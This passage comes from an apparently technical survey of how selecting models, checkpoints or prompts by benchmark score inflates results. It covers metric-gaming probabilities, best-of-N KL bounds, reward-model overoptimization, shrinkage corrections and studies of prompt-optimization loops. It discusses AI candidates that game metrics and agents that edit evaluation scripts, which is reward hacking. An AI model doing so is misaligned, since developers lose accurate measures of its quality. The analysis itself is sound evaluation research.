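With 20 candidates, this limit is 2% if one in a thousand candidates games the metrics, 18% if one in a hundred does, and 64% if one in twenty does. The chance that the winner games the metrics reaches this limit only when a gaming candidate beats every honest one.

The simpler limit, Np, holds even if the candidates are not independent. For checkpoints from one run, the probability that the selected one games the metrics will often be well below Np. In the extreme case, either all of them game the metrics or none do, so the selected checkpoint does so with probability p and the choice makes no difference.

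The limit is reassuring when gaming is rare, but it is high when 5% of candidates game the metric. How close selection comes to it depends on how the developer uses the scores. MacDermott's developer stops at the first model that passes, so a suspiciously perfect score has no advantage over a bare pass. Most developers score all their candidates and take the highest, which favors the perfect score. On the flawed coding benchmark, stopping at the first pass gave a 14% chance of keeping a gaming candidate. Taking the highest of 20 scores could raise that to as much as 64%, if gaming earns scores that honest candidates can't match.

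Developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Later candidates are then not fresh draws, as in Hu and Tang's prompt loops, and p can rise. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers pick the highest-scoring candidate and search adaptively. He argues that development is still largely a matter of trying things until one scores well, and that overfitting to data used only for choosing is a much smaller problem in practice. His argument seems to fit a single choice among twenty checkpoints better than a long search guided by one benchmark.

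### How far one choice can shift a trait

Selection also has a limit when gaming is a matter of degree. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much a procedure changes the probabilities of different outcomes. For each outcome, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

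For keeping the best of N independent candidates, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

The first term arises because selection can make the best kind of candidate up to N times as common among winners as in the pool. Most winners are a little below the top, and selection favors them by less, so the average is lower by (N − 1)/N. For 20 candidates the result is 2.05 nats, or about three bits, which is the information in the answers to three yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the possibilities. The figure grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats for a pool of 1,000 candidates.

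Many papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. The formula keeps growing without limit as the number of samples rises, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because always choosing the better answer only doubles its probability. The same reasoning applies to a trait that candidates either have or lack. If half of the candidates already game the metrics, selection can at most double the chance of picking one that does, however many candidates there are.

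The divergence limits how far the winner's gaming can exceed the pool's average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that if the rewards of the options follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The same proof works for gaming in place of reward. With 20 candidates, the winner's expected gaming can be at most 2.02 standard deviations above the pool's average. This is close to the exact value of 1.87 for a developer who could see gaming directly and picked the model that gamed most. Raising gaming by five standard deviations in one choice would take at least 12.5 nats, which requires more than 700,000 candidates.

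These limits are measured in standard deviations of the candidate pool. Two standard deviations is a tiny amount of gaming if all the candidates barely game the metrics, and a large amount if some of them game heavily.

### Selection and training against the same grader

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, compared selection and training experimentally, though the selection was among answers rather than checkpoints. A reward model scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers and used them as imperfect proxies.

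The researchers then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model wrote n answers to a prompt and the proxy picked one, with no change to any weights. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score was the reward. The researchers wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and found that the gold reward R followed two different curves:

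- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

They fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly.

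The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Selection alone can therefore make answers worse if it goes far enough.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. But Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare the strength of different methods. A model can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. Selecting from 20 candidates is limited to 2.05 nats of divergence, but a training run that exceeds this doesn't necessarily game the metrics more.

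When the researchers instead compared the methods at the same proxy score, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak of gold reward. For each point gained on the proxy, both methods lost broadly similar amounts to the proxy's errors, which counts against the idea that selection is a gentler kind of optimization. Selection is weaker mainly because it runs out of candidates sooner.

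### From answers to checkpoints

Choosing among sampled answers is only an analogy for choosing among checkpoints. Best-of-n sampling makes a new choice for every prompt, so it can exploit a different flaw in the grader each time. A developer chooses a checkpoint once, and that checkpoint then answers every prompt with the same tendencies. A researcher can also sample thousands of independent answers, while checkpoints are few and resemble one another. These differences suggest that choosing a checkpoint exploits a grader less than best-of-n sampling does.

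On the other hand, the model that wrote the sampled answers had never trained on the proxy, while checkpoints may already have adapted to the judge that chooses among them, as in PragReST. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can. The 2022 experiments did not cover agents that edit evaluation scripts, like those in Atinafu and Cohen's tests.

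*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as its measure of quality.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness is clear. They fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,024 answers and measured how far each reward model's curve differed from the true one. This measure, taken from selection alone, also strongly predicted how well a model performed after reinforcement learning with the same reward model. A grader whose scores are misleading in selection is therefore likely to be misleading in training. A developer who finds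 a grader unsafe to train against shouldn't assume it is safe to use for selection.

### How many candidates are too many

Theory since 2022 has also clarified when selecting from more candidates does harm. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) evaluates selection by win rate, or how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. It proves that best-of-N selection is optimal by this standard if the grader usually ranks pairs of answers correctly and N is well chosen. If N is too large, selection can still exploit the grader's errors.

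The right number of answers to select from depends on how much preference data the grader was trained on. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain took many times more data. Their theory implies that a developer should let the divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of preference data, because selecting harder risks fitting the proxy's errors.

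*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of picking the highest-scoring of N candidates depends on the top of the score range, because the winner usually comes from about the top 1/N of scores. Adding candidates can lower quality only if higher scores go with worse answers somewhere near the top. This never happens if the grader's errors are unrelated to quality and follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are common enough, the winner's average quality eventually falls back to that of a random pick as candidates are added. It can fall below that if the errors vary most among the worst answers.

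Gui and colleagues also derive a limit with the same form as the one on gaming. If a flaw affects only the top share δ of scores, it can change the winner's average quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the distance between the worst and best possible quality. A flaw confined to the top thousandth of scores can lower the winner's average quality by at most 2% of that distance when N is 20, but by up to 63% when N is 1,000. A developer who has tested a grader only on small pools cannot assume it will remain reliable on large ones.

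They then examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. This is good evidence that selecting from a few dozen options with an imperfect grader usually improves quality. It is weaker evidence about gaming, which can rise along with quality.

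The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when the model chose between two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, choosing between two answers was already less accurate than taking one at random, and accuracy fell by between 7.6 and 17.1 points over the same range.

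## The case that the winner's lead is mostly luck

In the ten-model example, the winner's score was about 7 points too high even though no model had gamed the metrics. The statisticians argue that this kind of luck usually accounts for most of a winner's lead over the pool, and that the developer should first correct the estimate.

By the covariance formula, if quality, gaming and luck are independent, the winner's average lead over the pool divides among them in proportion to their variances. Suppose that in a pool of twenty checkpoints, the standard deviation is 2 points for quality, 0.5 for gaming and 2.65 for luck, which is the chance error on 300 problems at about 70% accuracy. The variances are then 4, 0.25 and 7, and the winner leads the pool by 6.3 points on average, with 3.9 from luck, 2.2 from quality and 0.14 from gaming. Only the standard deviation for luck is based on the size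 of the selection set. The other two are assumptions, and a pool in which some checkpoints game heavily would give a different answer.

### The optimizer's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from bidding. If several contractors estimate the cost of a job with some error, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money on the contract. Harrison and March (1984) discussed the same kind of disappointment in a paper on "postdecision surprises". Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

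In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. Real differences between the options reduce this figure, but slowly. If the true values are 1 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives this last figure, replacing the 0.22 originally published. For checkpoints tested on 300 problems, the error has a standard deviation of 2.65 points. If three checkpoints had true accuracies 2.65 points apart, the winner's score would be about 1.4 points too high on average.

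Luck can also make the wrong model win. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier's settings on 1,000 random samples of 64 examples each, using cross-validation, which holds back each part of the data in turn to test the model. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the tuning had begun to fit peculiarities of each sample.

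They then compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen benchmark data sets. The flexible version had a separate setting for each input feature, so it could do everything the simple version could. On eight of the data sets, the flexible version had the better average selection score but the worse average test error, although some of the differences were small. On a heart disease data set, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Having more settings gave the tuning more ways to fit the sample. Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as freedom from bias.

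### Shrinking a score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about options of that kind. For a checkpoint, we assume for now that G is zero, so M = Q + E. Across the pool, quality follows a bell curve with mean m, and luck follows an independent bell curve with mean zero.

Average quality then rises in a straight line with the score, just as gaming did in the covariance formula. The slope is Cov(Q, M)/Var(M). Since luck is unrelated to quality, Cov(Q, M) is simply Var(Q), and the expected quality of a candidate with score M is

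m + S × (M − m), where S = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the score toward the average. S, the fraction of an advantage that remains after luck is removed, plays the same role as heritability in the breeder's equation.

Suppose the pool's mean is 70, Var(Q) is 4 and Var(E) is 7. S is then 4/11, or about 0.36. A checkpoint that scored 76 has an expected quality of 70 + 0.36 × 6, or about 72.2. Its true quality has a standard deviation of 1.6 points around that figure.

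This correction is the same whether the checkpoint was the best of twenty or the only one tested. The formula gives the average quality of all checkpoints that score 76, and once the developer knows a checkpoint's score, its rank adds no information about its quality. But this depends on knowing m and Var(Q). A developer who overestimates how much the checkpoints differ in quality will shrink the winner's score too little.

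Hu and Tang derived a version of the formula for candidates that share some of their luck. The developer shrinks the gaps between candidates using only the variance of each one's separate luck. The developer must correct the pool's average separately, because shared luck can raise or lower it.

They tested this on instructions that language models had rewritten, estimating S from each run's own results. With 16 test items, the winners' uncorrected leads averaged 5.0 points higher than their leads on held-out items. After shrinkage, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the held-out average. The correction is less dependable for any single run, since estimates of S from individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

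### When the highest score is still the right choice

If every candidate comes from the same pool and has equally noisy scores, S is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then lowers above-average scores and raises below-average ones without changing their order. In the example, scores of 76, 74 and 71 become 72.2, 71.5 and 70.4. The developer should still choose the first checkpoint, but shouldn't expect it to perform at 76. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, likewise argues that a naive estimate of the value of an optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, even though the decisions aren't necessarily bad.

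The size of the estimate matters when the developer compares the winner with something outside the pool. If the model already in use has a well-measured quality of 74, the developer should keep it, even though the new checkpoint scored 76.

Gelman's example is a decision tree in which someone picks the option that looks best at each branch, then adds up the estimated payoffs to value the whole tree. Each pick is the best available, but the total is too high. Something similar happens when a developer compares two training methods by the best checkpoint from each. Suppose one run saved 31 checkpoints and the other saved 10, all equally good and with independent errors. On 300 problems, luck adds about 5.4 points to the best score from the first run and 4.1 to the best from the second. The method with more checkpoints therefore appears about 1.4 points better, even though the two methods are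 equal.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

S is smaller for a candidate with noisier scores. In the next example, two candidates come from a pool with a mean quality of 70 and a standard deviation of 3. The erratic candidate has the higher logged score, but the steady one has the higher expected quality.

| Candidate | Logged score | Standard deviation of luck | S | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
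| Steady | 75 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 74.0 |
| Erratic | 78 | 6 | 0.2 | 71.6 |

A developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate will get the erratic one and lose an expected 2.4 points of quality, even though no candidate has gamed the metrics.

Candidates with noisier scores have an advantage, particularly in a large pool. Suppose twenty candidates are equally good, but luck shifts the scores of nineteen with a standard deviation of 2 points and the score of the other with a standard deviation of 6. The noisier candidate has the highest score about 27% of the time, rather than the 5% that equal chances would give it. Even if its true quality is 2 points below the others', it wins about 18% of the time. Its very low scores don't cancel this advantage, because finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

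Some candidates can have noisier scores than others, commonly because they took tests of different lengths. Hu and Tang note that the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on progressively larger sets of tasks, so some scores are based on fewer tasks than others. Failures can also occur together, as when an agent's crash spoils a whole batch of results. Erratic answers alone don't make a score noisier. If each right-or-wrong problem is an independent draw and counts once, two candidates with the same accuracy on tests of the same length have equally noisy scores.

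Training runs can also be unstable. If the candidate is a hyperparameter setting and its results depend heavily on the random seed, one good run may be luck, and the next run with that setting may be much worse. But if the developer keeps the checkpoint from the good run, the seed's effect on its weights stays and is part of the checkpoint's true quality.

Shrinkage can also change which candidate is chosen when candidates come from different pools. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite of an instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. Before it is measured, a new rewrite therefore has a lower expected quality than the current version. Suppose rewrites change the true score by −2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4. Then S is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the expected true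 change is −2 + 0.2 × (measured change + 2). This is positive only if the measured improvement is more than 8 points.

### Estimating the correction from the whole pool

A developer can calculate Var(E), the variance due to chance, from the number of test items but cannot observe Var(Q). The simplest estimate of Var(Q) is the variance of the logged scores minus Var(E). If the logged scores have a variance of 11 and Var(E) is 7, the estimate is 4.

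This estimate is rough because it uses only twenty checkpoints. A variance estimated from twenty independent scores is typically off by about a third, so the true variance could easily be anywhere from about 7.4 to 14.6. S would then be between 0.06 and 0.52, and the expected quality of the checkpoint that scored 76 would be between 70.3 and 73.1.

For larger pools, Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a correction that doesn't assume quality follows a bell curve. Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956. Let f(M) be the density of scores in the pool, meaning how common scores near M are. If luck follows a bell curve with the same variance for every candidate, the formula is

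expected quality = M + Var(E) × (slope of log f at M)

Near the top of the pool, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. A score of 76 could come from a checkpoint of quality 73 with good luck or one of quality 79 with equally bad luck, but checkpoints of quality 73 are more common.

The formula follows from differentiating f. The density at M is a sum over every possible quality Q, where each term is how common that quality is times how likely it is to produce the score M. Differentiating with respect to M multiplies each term by (Q − M)/Var(E). Dividing the new sum by f gives the average of that factor over all candidates that score M, which is (expected quality − M)/Var(E). The derivative of f divided by f is also the slope of log f, so setting the two expressions equal and solving for expected quality gives the formula. The distribution of quality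 no longer appears, so the developer needs only the scores and the amount of noise. If quality follows a bell curve, the result is the same as the earlier shrinkage formula.

Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, gives an example in which the distribution of scores in the pool matters a great deal. Researchers had compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy people. Each gene had a score, and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 1. Straight-line shrinkage reduced a score of 4 to 0.9, while Tweedie's formula, with a flexible curve fitted to all the scores, reduced it only to 2.6. Most of the genes showed little or no real difference, but a few seemed to show a large one. Straight-line shrinkage reduces every score by the same factor, so it shrinks the score of an exceptional gene too much.

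A pool with one much better checkpoint among many near-copies would pose the same problem, but Efron notes that samples of about 20 would offer little hope of seeing such detail. Tweedie's formula is therefore more useful for searches through hundreds or thousands of model variants than for the checkpoints of one run. Geneticists work with numbers that large, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how they use the formula to correct the apparent effects of genetic variants, using the results for all the variants in a study.

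When candidates' scores are equally noisy, the formula never changes their order, whatever the distribution of their quality. A candidate with a higher score always has an expected quality at least as high as one with a lower score.

### Error that a second sample repeats

These corrections treat all the error in a score as luck. When a developer estimates Var(Q) by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the scores, the remainder also includes any variation in gaming. The formula then estimates Q + G, the score the candidate would get on fresh items. Hu and Tang's corrected leads agreed closely with that sum, since their held-out scores came from the same metric. A larger selection set brings S closer to 1, so the developer corrects the score less and leaves nearly all of the gaming in it.

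Shrinkage can even help a candidate that games the metric, because a trick that works on almost every item gives consistent scores, and shrinkage reduces consistent scores least. Suppose 5 points of the steady candidate's score in the table come from a judge's preference for long answers. Its corrected score is still 74, which beats the erratic candidate's 71.6, though only about 69 of the steady candidate's points reflect quality.

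Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the same weakness in the choice of treatments, such as which discount to offer a customer or which city to send a refugee to. Researchers often fit a model that predicts the result of each possible choice, pick the choices with the best predictions, and use a model to estimate the benefit. To avoid the winner's curse, they may make the choices with a model fitted to one part of the data and estimate the benefit with a model fitted to the other. This works if the errors are random noise, but Bastani and colleagues proved that it can fail completely if the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship however much data it has.

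The proof uses a treatment t that can take any value from 0 to 1, such as a dose. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to a peak y at dose p, then falls in a straight line to 0 at dose 1. The researcher has unlimited, noiseless data from doses spread evenly over the range, but fits a single straight line through zero. The best-fitting line has a slope of (1 + p)y/2. Because this line always rises, the researcher picks the highest dose, 1, and predicts an outcome of (1 + p)y/2, while the true outcome at that dose is 0.

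If the peak is 100 and comes at a dose of 0.99, the line predicts 99.5 for a dose that achieves nothing. Yet its typical error (the root mean square) is only 5.8, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. Splitting the data in half does not reveal the error, because both halves give the same line and therefore the same prediction of 99.5. The data contain no noise, so luck plays no part in the error.

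Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem in a simulation of refugee placement, which they built so that no method of assigning people to cities could beat random assignment. The usual model-based method still showed employment gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of refugee placement. The published gains could still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research teams established gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

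Their result does not apply directly to every choice among checkpoints. They note that ordinary corrections work when there are a few fixed options and the researcher measures each one's average result directly, as in a test of two versions of a web page. A developer who measures twenty checkpoints on a random sample of items is in that position if they care only about the metric itself, and can remove the bias by measuring the winner again on fresh items.

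The developer usually wants true quality, though, and the metric is a model of it. A judge biased toward long answers is like a straight line fitted to curved data. It may grade most answers sensibly and still overrate long, empty ones. Gaming behaves like the error of a misspecified model. It comes from how the metric measures the candidate, so it recurs in a new sample.

The straight-line example is more severe than most checkpoint selection because the researcher can pick any dose, including the worst. Suppose the researcher must instead choose from twenty doses drawn at random. The line still predicts the best outcome for the highest dose, but that dose lies beyond the peak only if at least one of the twenty falls in the last hundredth of the range, which happens about 18% of the time. In those cases, the true outcome averages a little under 50, while the line predicts more than 98. The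 rest of the time, the highest dose is the best of the twenty.

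## How much luck the winner's score contains in practice

Nearly all the evidence below comes from studies that picked a winner on one set of items and then scored it on a fresh set with the same metric. The drop in score is a good measure of the luck in the winner's first score, but it doesn't measure gaming, because gaming raises both scores alike.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics and commonsense questions, producing 1,038 checkpoints across 75 runs. For each run, they split the test items at random into two halves, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They averaged the results over 200 splits.

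On the half of the items used to choose the checkpoint, the winner beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points. On the other half, it led by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Almost all of the apparent lead was therefore luck, although the interval allows a real gain of about a third of a point, or a quarter of the lead on the first half.

The experiment undermines the common assumption that choosing a run's best-scoring checkpoint works better than keeping the last one. The winner may still be better than the average checkpoint in its pool, since the last checkpoint has had the most training and is therefore harder to beat than a random one.

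In 60 of the mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 32 validation examples, then chose again using all 305 to 313, and tested both choices on separate items. The larger set raised accuracy slightly, by 0.32 points (interval 0.10 to 0.56). The checkpoint chosen with 32 examples was 0.31 points worse than the last one, and the checkpoint chosen with the full set was 0.01 points better (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Results varied across the 19 configurations (combinations of model, task and training method), with the chosen checkpoint scoring higher than the last one in 9 and lower in 10.

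Choosing by validation loss did worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was 0.70 points less accurate than the last one, and here the interval excluded zero. A third rule, which needs no answer key, picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. Its lead shrank by only 0.31 points on new items, compared with 1.29 for choosing by accuracy, but it didn't clearly beat the last checkpoint either.

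Most of these analyses reused existing runs, so Chang and colleagues also ran a stricter replication. They fixed the procedure in advance, trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, and chose every checkpoint before scoring any on 4,000 test questions. Choosing checkpoints with 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 raised accuracy by 0.87 points. The gain over using the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. In another extension, with 1,024 distinct mathematics questions, the larger set added 0.40 points, and it was again unclear whether choosing a checkpoint was better than using the last one.

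All of this concerns fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. A run that deteriorates toward its end would give selection more to do.

### Instructions that a model rewrites

A developer chooses a checkpoint once per training run, but in the prompt loops that Hu and Tang studied, the program chooses repeatedly using the same selection set. With four new versions in each round, it compares up to 80 candidates on that set over 20 rounds. Under the basic rule, which Hu and Tang call "greedy", the program keeps the best new version whenever it beats the current one.

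After some exploratory runs, they wrote down a design and five hypotheses before starting the main study. The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They ran each combination of task, model and acceptance rule eight times. The failure examples shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They measured real accuracy on a fresh set of 600 held-out items.

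| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Inflation is lower with 256 selection items than with 16 | Supported in three of four settings; on Banking77 the drop was 10.5 points but not statistically significant |
| Real gains are larger with 256 items | Supported on TREC, by 10.5 and 6.4 points for the two models; no clear difference on GSM8K |
| With 16 items, greedy loops make Banking77 accuracy worse | Not supported; the average change was −0.6 points |
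| A rule calibrated on pilot runs beats greedy | Not supported; it ended 2.1 points lower |
| Confirming each winner on a second half of the items beats greedy | Not supported; it ended 1.6 points lower |

The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. This was the study's clearest result, and it matters most where the loop didn't improve held-out accuracy. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

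The loops made real progress on TREC. They raised the smaller model's held-out accuracy by 13.7 points with 16 items and by 24.2 points with 256. Much of the gain came from the first rewrite, because the starting instruction was a single short sentence.

Hu and Tang therefore tried a harder case, with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an instruction that was already competent. Over eight runs with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by an average of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out scores changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the loops' scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out scores rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang treat the combined significance tests as exploratory because they added four of the eight runs after seeing the results of the others.

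### Lock-in

Reusing a selection set also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. The current instruction was often selected partly because of luck on those items. Every new version has to beat that lucky score, so one that is really better can lose.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it got 12 of the 16 selection items right, which is 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 68% needs at least 13 right answers to replace it. If the rewrite's errors are independent of the incumbent's, this happens about 20% of the time. If the incumbent had scored 10 out of 16, close to its true accuracy, the same rewrite would have replaced it about 59% of the time.

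The error in a measured gain is the new version's error minus the incumbent's, so the incumbent's luck acts as an unintended threshold for replacing it. The threshold is lower if both versions are lucky on the same items, which is likely when one is a rewrite of the other. Lock-in is therefore weaker when rivals share more of the incumbent's luck.

The data fit this account but don't prove it. In loops with 16 items, changes accepted in the first round looked 9.1 points better than they were. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won on those items, looked 5.2 points better than they were, whereas a model of selection on fresh items gives 9.7. In a separate set of runs, the share of rewrites that scored above the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on held-out items fell only from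 50% to 16%. Most of the missed improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. The share of rewrites that improved by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, nearly as steeply as the share that scored above the incumbent on the selection set.

Lock-in may even protect a loop when most rewrites are harmful, because an incumbent with a lucky score keeps out bad rewrites as well as good ones. Hu and Tang tested this in one setting by comparing three runs that drew new selection items every round with three that kept the same items. The runs with new items accepted twice as many changes, but 39% of those changes were harmful, compared with 25% in the runs with fixed items. They also gained less, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. With so few runs, the difference in harmful changes could be due to chance, and the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

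### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Greedy acceptance ignores noise, so a stricter rule looks like an obvious improvement. Hu and Tang compared it with three alternatives in the main study:

- McNemar's test considers only the items on which the two versions differ, and accepts the new one if chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
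- The pilot-calibrated rule shrinks each measured gain, using earlier runs to estimate how much rewrites usually help or harm, and accepts a change only if the expected true gain is positive.

Caution helped when making a single decision on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the pilot-calibrated rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. The greedy rule accepted a change in 44% of decisions and the calibrated rule in 8%, but more than half of the changes each rule accepted were harmful.

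The advantage disappeared over whole runs. Across 32 pooled pairs of runs with 16 items, the calibrated rule finished 2.1 points below greedy, with an interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy, but that difference could easily be chance.

McNemar's test did far worse on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points below greedy for the smaller model and 12.3 below for the larger. With 16 items, a new version must win on at least five to pass, even if it loses on none. Across eight runs with the smaller model, the test accepted two changes, while greedy accepted 22. Most of the changes the test blocked were real improvements, because rewriting a one-sentence instruction helped on this task.

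Lock-in may explain why greedy acceptance did well. If the incumbent's luck already makes greedy acceptance conservative enough, a stricter rule adds unnecessary caution. Hu and Tang don't establish this, but they decline to recommend any of the three rules as a general remedy for reusing a selection set.

### Prompt optimizers

The same inflation appears in software that developers already use. GEPA improves a program's instruction by having a language model reflect on the program's failures, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions in advance and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B performing the task, and scored the results on 600 held-out items.

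With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2 points. On Banking77, the score rose by 18.8 points and the real improvement was 1.2 points. On GSM8K, the score rose by 6.2 points, although the program was 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 validation items, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA uses these validation scores to choose a program, but its published results come from separate test sets.

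More validation items did not make GEPA's programs better. With a budget of 2,250 evaluations, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. A smaller set needs fewer evaluations per program, so GEPA could build a pool of 91 programs with 16 items but only 9 with 256. Searching more programs seems to have made up for choosing among them with noisier scores. It also made the validation score less trustworthy, and in the longer runs with 16 items that score overstated the TREC gain by 26.5 points.

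MIPROv2 tries nearly the same instructions whatever the size of the validation set, so it gives a cleaner comparison. On TREC, its chosen program gained 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, luck inflated the validation score and led MIPROv2 to choose a worse program. The score implied a 5-point gain, but the program was 1.6 points worse than the one it replaced.

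### A small audit of the final result

A developer can measure a loop's progress without changing how the loop selects candidates. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 items that the search had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and the typical error (root mean square) was 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking the measured gains required no extra resources and also removed nearly all of the average bias. It left a typical error of 10.7 points because it doesn't remove luck that all the candidates share.

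An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain in these runs was 6.2. Distinguishing gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. For loops that already used 256 items for selection, a 64-item audit was less accurate than the loop's own score, with a typical error of 6.7 points compared with 4.7.

### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

Earlier evidence from machine learning seems to point the other way. By 2019, researchers had tested image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade and had always published what scored best. If luck had driven the rankings, they should have changed when the classifiers were tested on new images.

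Recht and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell on the new images, but not in the pattern that luck would produce. Each point that a model had gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one, so the later models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, lost the least. The paper attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

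*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, while their score on the private part stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. The gap between the two scores shows how far contestants have adapted to the public part.

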